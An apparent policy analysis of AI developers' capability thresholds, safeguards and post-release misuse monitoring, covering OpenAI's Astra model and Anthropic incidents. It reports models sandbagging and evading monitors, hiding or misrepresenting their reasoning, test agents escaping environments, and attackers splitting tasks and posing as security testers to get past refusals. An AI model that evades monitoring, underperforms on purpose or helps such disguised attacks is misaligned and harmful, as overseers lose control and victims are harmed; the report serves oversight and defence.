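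Anthropic keeps a threshold for harmful manipulation in the separate framework it uses to comply with Californian and European law. In one of the 5.1 tests, which involved running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with that threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are fair reasons to distrust the test, but in biology the company has treated similar uncertainty as a reason to assume that its models have crossed the threshold for known weapons.

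### Astra

OpenAI had treated some of its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development, was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it ran as an agent. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

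#### The pause in training

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development because of safety concerns.

It is unclear how much of the pause was due to the threshold. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face by its own test agents. It later described the two-week pause as coming after the break-in, and used the pause to secure its model-training systems. However, it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. The pause was partial, since smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls.

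OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It formally rated Astra Critical four days later. On a strict reading, OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model never took full effect, because OpenAI had prepared the safeguards by then. This may be how the promise should work if a company acts on early evidence. It also means that nobody has yet seen OpenAI keep a model on hold for lack of good enough safeguards.

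Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic held this view even though it had just raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of incidents involving its own models. Axios also reported that both companies had slowed or limited some releases, but neither was stopping.

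#### What the tests showed

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. The score is hard to interpret because the test was saturated and might have been contaminated.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, all in the same widely used piece of browser software. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and used far fewer tokens. With only 20 tasks, a score of 50% would have an interval from about 28% to 72% by the approximation used earlier, so the set is better for showing a large difference between two models than for measuring either one precisely.

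During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers. Finding them is better evidence against contamination than the score, since the model could hardly have memorised answers that had not been published.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This test is much closer than a benchmark to the wording of the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in real, hardened systems. OpenAI concluded from all the evidence that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

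The published benchmark scores came from a version with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defensive cybersecurity work. Ordinary customers get a product that refuses more requests. OpenAI was right to test the less restricted version to find out whether the model had crossed a threshold, but the scores overstate what most people could do with the model they can buy.

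#### The safeguards and the release

Because Astra was Critical, OpenAI had to guard against both misuse and harmful actions the model might take on its own. To address misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The refusal rate alone is not enough to establish that the safeguards are sufficient, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and refusals are only the first layer of protection. OpenAI also runs classifiers, looks for patterns across a user's conversations, and makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice the attacker.

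The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was mixed. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also put monitors on every external use of Astra with tools. These monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that appears to go beyond what the user authorised.

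But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results mostly come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They still seriously weaken the case for release, because monitoring is meant to protect people if training has failed, and a model prone to misbehaving would have a reason to evade the monitors without being told to.

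OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning, and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions, and access through Daybreak Blue was to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing flaws as attacks using AI increased.

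Before the release, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that OpenAI would keep to the delay under commercial pressure, and noted that the company's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks. The delay was short, but OpenAI may have released Astra quickly either because it was under pressure or because its safeguards were ready. OpenAI brought in outside testers, but decided for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable.

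### What the thresholds changed

The table compares the decisions.

| Model | What the developer concluded | Did its framework require stronger safeguards? | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the threshold for known biological weapons | Yes, once Anthropic treated it as over the threshold | The public, with biology safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Yes | The public, with biology safeguards |
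| Claude Mythos Preview | Very strong cyber abilities, with no cyber threshold to cross | Not for cyber | Selected organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Treated as over the threshold for known biological weapons, but not novel ones | For known biological weapons, not for cyber | The public with wide blocking; trusted partners with less |
| Model 2 | More capable than Mythos 5 | Not the stated reason for keeping it private | Anthropic's staff |
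| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Yes, during development too | The public, with advanced cyber functions restricted |

In these cases, thresholds led developers to change their safeguards and, with Astra, also contributed to a delay, but they didn't permanently keep any model from the public. This is largely what developers commit to in their frameworks.

Two of the strictest restrictions did not result from a developer's capability thresholds. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to, and the government cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 because of a problem with the model's safeguards. Developers may restrict a model because they fear blame, lawsuits or regulation, or because they think it is dangerous. So a company that adds safeguards after a model crosses a threshold might have added them without the threshold.

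The cases may also understate the effect of thresholds. If a developer abandoned a model early because it could not meet the requirements, outsiders might never hear of it. A threshold can also lead a company to prepare safeguards months in advance, which makes the eventual release look easy. Anthropic and OpenAI both had biology safeguards ready in 2025, and their frameworks had already specified what to prepare for.

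Restricted access has become the main alternative to full release or no release. Developers can limit a model to a list of approved organisations, give vetted users extra functions, or offer a narrower product built on the stronger model. Each option suits cybersecurity fairly well, because defenders have an obvious use for the same abilities as attackers and many of them work for organisations that a developer can identify. The June order showed a practical limit of restricting access by user, because Anthropic had to shut out everyone when it could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

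### Doubts inside the companies

By November, some employees at both companies thought that even restricted releases might be too dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

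Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through particular products for business, science or mathematics, much as Claude Security already does with Mythos 5.1. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

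The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not report how many employees share their views. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But employees have seen models that outsiders cannot test, and what they said about models hiding their reasoning fits what OpenAI had already published about Astra.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in, which mostly involved an unreleased research model, supports that point.

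## What does use after release show that testing did not?

After release, a developer can see who uses its model, what they ask for and how well its safeguards work across millions of requests. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that tests can show that a model could help with an attack, but not that anyone would use it for one.

Usage studies describe what large numbers of people do with a model. To protect privacy, a developer can have a model sort conversations into groups and show staff only summaries. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described such a system at Anthropic in *Clio* (2024). It normally leaves out very small groups, because a summary of a few people's conversations might identify them. The system is therefore poor at finding a lone attacker, though it is good at showing what most people do.

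A narrower search can find rarer uses. Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful purposes. The search covered only accounts Anthropic could connect to those institutions.

Misuse investigations usually start with a warning. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The block would have looked like a success if staff had not investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to receive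 the requests that Claude would refuse.

Investigations like this reveal methods and motives, but not how common misuse is, because Anthropic publishes its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Its enforcement totals don't show how common misuse is either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but the reasons for a ban can range from using Claude in an unsupported country to planning an attack.

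Incident reports cover only failures that somebody noticed. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that one incident in the company's own tests went undetected for about three months, until OpenAI disclosed a similar failure and Anthropic searched its records. One company's report can therefore help another find a problem it has missed.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to find ways around safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic included one in its plan for protecting Claude Opus 4, along with classifiers, review of conversations after they happen, and a process for responding quickly to new bypasses. A bounty attracts more people than a company could employ, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that the safeguards are sound. Mowshowitz notes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new bypasses than Anthropic's other channels.

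Real use also shows where safeguards block too much. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with expert advice and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the new version blocks far fewer harmless requests.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers, and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 targets and reports that a handful succeeded. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

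The attackers built a scaffold that divided each operation into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers pretended to work for security companies doing defensive tests. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and their own software mainly connected those tools to the model.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took Claude 1 to 4 hours. At that rate, one person could supervise at least six such operations at once. So Claude could greatly increase the number of attempts (A in the earlier formula for harm), even if it did nothing a skilled hacker couldn't do.

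Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so the estimate may leave out human work done elsewhere. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Testers who sent openly malicious requests before release would have learned little, since the attackers disguised theirs. A benchmark of separate hacking exercises could have shown that Claude had many of the necessary skills, but not how much one team could do by running many copies at once. Testers would come closest to the real attack by giving the model a good scaffold and standard tools, leaving its safeguards on, and disguising and dividing the work of attacking a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks cover part of this, though they mainly measure capability.

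Even that test would have shown only that such a campaign was possible, not who would try it or how many break-ins would succeed before anyone noticed. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. To find out whether monitoring would catch such a campaign, testers would have had to run their own for days against the monitoring Anthropic used in practice.

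### What later investigations found

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the methods of the 2025 campaign. Anyone could download scaffolds with much of the functionality that the first group had built for itself. A developer that had assumed only well-resourced groups could run such a campaign would have had to revise that assumption within a year, even if its model had not changed.

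Attackers also hid behind legitimate customers. For a month, one political hacker used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The requests appeared to come from the real customers, who paid for the computing. A developer that relaxes its safeguards for trusted customers therefore has to consider who else might obtain their keys.

Anthropic found no such misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation (training another model on their output). One would expect this if the models' safeguards worked. But Fable 5 was public for less than three months of the period, and was offline for 19 days of that time.

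OpenAI's own investigations led it to a more modest conclusion in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), which was that attackers mostly added AI to familiar methods to work faster and did not gain new abilities from its models. The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because Anthropic counts greater speed and scale as uplift. Neither company had a comparison group, so Anthropic's estimates of uplift depend on its investigators' judgement of what the attackers could have done without Claude.

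The biology cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes five, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one, a researcher spent weeks planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked these requests, so the researcher used weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help they gave to be mostly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for work on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity could also help someone strengthen one.

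Two more cases involved toxins. The classifiers allowed most of this work by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop trained scientists from studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The classifiers could have passed every test of their intended purpose and still allowed this work. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably detect a scientist's intent, and that the company should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

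### Eleven months without a required safeguard

From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the outside vendor workers who talk to its models and rate their answers. Anthropic uses this feedback in training. The company disclosed the gap in August 2026.

Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's *Risk Report*. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted the workers, but many vendors could not have screened out even the kind of attacker that Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

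A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so reviewers saw no alerts, just as they would have if there had been no dangerous requests. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February *Risk Report*, and Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a possible source of risk. A bug bounty would probably not have helped, because its participants look for ways to beat classifiers that are running.

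When Anthropic found the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
| Vendors' workers, in exercises that asked them to seek dangerous answers | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
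| Other vendors' workers | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic thought an attacker could have been hired for a role that involved asking for dangerous answers, and staff read only a small sample of those transcripts. If all 30 came from the vendors' 378 and none was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been concerning, at a 95% confidence level. The length of a conversation also matters less if the same person can start another one the next day. Workers had about 2,660 exchanges each on average, although the average doesn't show how evenly the exchanges were spread among them.

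Anthropic raised its estimate of the February risk to "low" and thought the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry, and suspects that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

Anthropic was already treating its models as able to help with known biological weapons, and none of this changed that verdict. But the contractors were using a different deployed system from the public. In the earlier formula, s, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, was close to 1 for the contractors, however low it was for the public. No test of the models' abilities would have revealed this. Anthropic might have found it much sooner by regularly sending, through every route to the models, a harmless test request designed to trigger the classifiers.

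An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a different failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had used a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models they had not been assigned. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without the biology classifiers that block requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company had withheld that model from the public, so restricting a model's release evidently does not ensure that only authorized people use it.

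### Patterns across many requests

Even classifiers that work on every route can miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking parts. In one case in Anthropic's threat report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. In another, a company ran fake dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real people over two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed that the users thought they were talking to a human.

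Looking at many requests together makes such patterns easier to find. Suppose a million people each send 100 requests a month, and ten of them are working on a harmful project. A monitor flags 10% of those ten people's requests and 2% of everyone else's. If staff review each alert separately, they face about two million a month, of which only 100 come from the ten. If they review only people with ten or more alerts that month, and the alerts are independent, they have about 40 people to check, including five or six of the ten.

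Real alerts aren't independent, because a virologist or a security tester might trigger the monitor every day. The method also fails if each of the ten attackers spreads the work over ten accounts, because each account would then average one alert, fewer than an ordinary user.

To count alerts in this way, a developer has to keep some record of what people asked, and it may need the conversations themselves to understand the alerts. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep none of their data. The research platform that Anthropic investigated in May 2026 used a service with this kind of agreement to hide its users' requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Anthropic also wants to detect attackers who take over a customer's account and use it against that customer,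 and it has caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests.

Customers have good reasons to object. A hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients confidentiality, and anything the developer stores could leak or end up in court. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, for a copyright case. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, some heavily regulated customers may leave.

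Thirty days is also a compromise for safety. A novice's attempt to make a biological weapon might take months, so staff might never see the whole project at once. A developer could keep only the alerts for longer, which would reveal less about customers than keeping everything, but it would still lose the requests that never triggered an alert. No developer can see all of the work when someone divides it among several companies' models, as the dating-app company did.

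### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to see how people use it and may have no account to ban. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system kept working because it ran on local models.

A developer therefore has to do more of its testing before it publishes the weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to anticipate what a skilled attacker could do with the model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it to stop refusing, and then to perform better on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking exercises.

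OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its High thresholds in both areas. The modified gpt-oss did worse, so OpenAI concluded that it was below High too. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models already available, but it was not a large advance.

This was a much better test of the planned release than one that left the model's refusals in place. But more than a year has passed since then, and others may have found better ways to train the model. The comparison with existing open-weight models could also lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns of.

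Many of the leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. None of these was among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025. Some do test for safety. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model was moderately safe by itself and safer with the company's system for screening risky conversations. People who download the weights don't get that system unless they build something similar.

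How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The commentary on Anthropic's report suggests that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. This is one writer's opinion, but if it were true, restricting Mythos 5 would barely limit what attackers could do.

Distillation could help narrow the gap. Anthropic tested its defences against it by training other models on conversations with Claude. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic does not yet consider the defences highly robust.

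### Can monitoring make up for weak tests?

If tests can't show how dangerous a model is, a developer might release it, watch closely and tighten the safeguards when something goes wrong. This can work for harms that build up gradually or happen many times. Anthropic stopped the espionage campaign after a handful of break-ins and used what it learned to improve its classifiers, though the victims of those break-ins were still harmed. If the first successful misuse could kill thousands of people, improving the safeguards afterwards would not prevent those deaths.

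Monitoring can sometimes catch the preparations for such an attack, though. Suppose an attacker needs a model's help for 12 weeks, and monitoring has a 20% chance of detecting the project each week. If the weeks are independent, the chance of catching it in time is about 93%. If a better model can give the same help in one week, the chance falls to 20%. So monitoring may become less protective as models improve, even if its weekly detection rate stays the same.

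Alarms may not be independent from week to week either. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology classifiers would have had no chance of raising an alarm about an attacker among its contractors.

Detection also has to lead to action that stops the attacker. The people behind the research platform regained access within days of Anthropic's bans, and work on the virus continued, with Claude helping edit the results.
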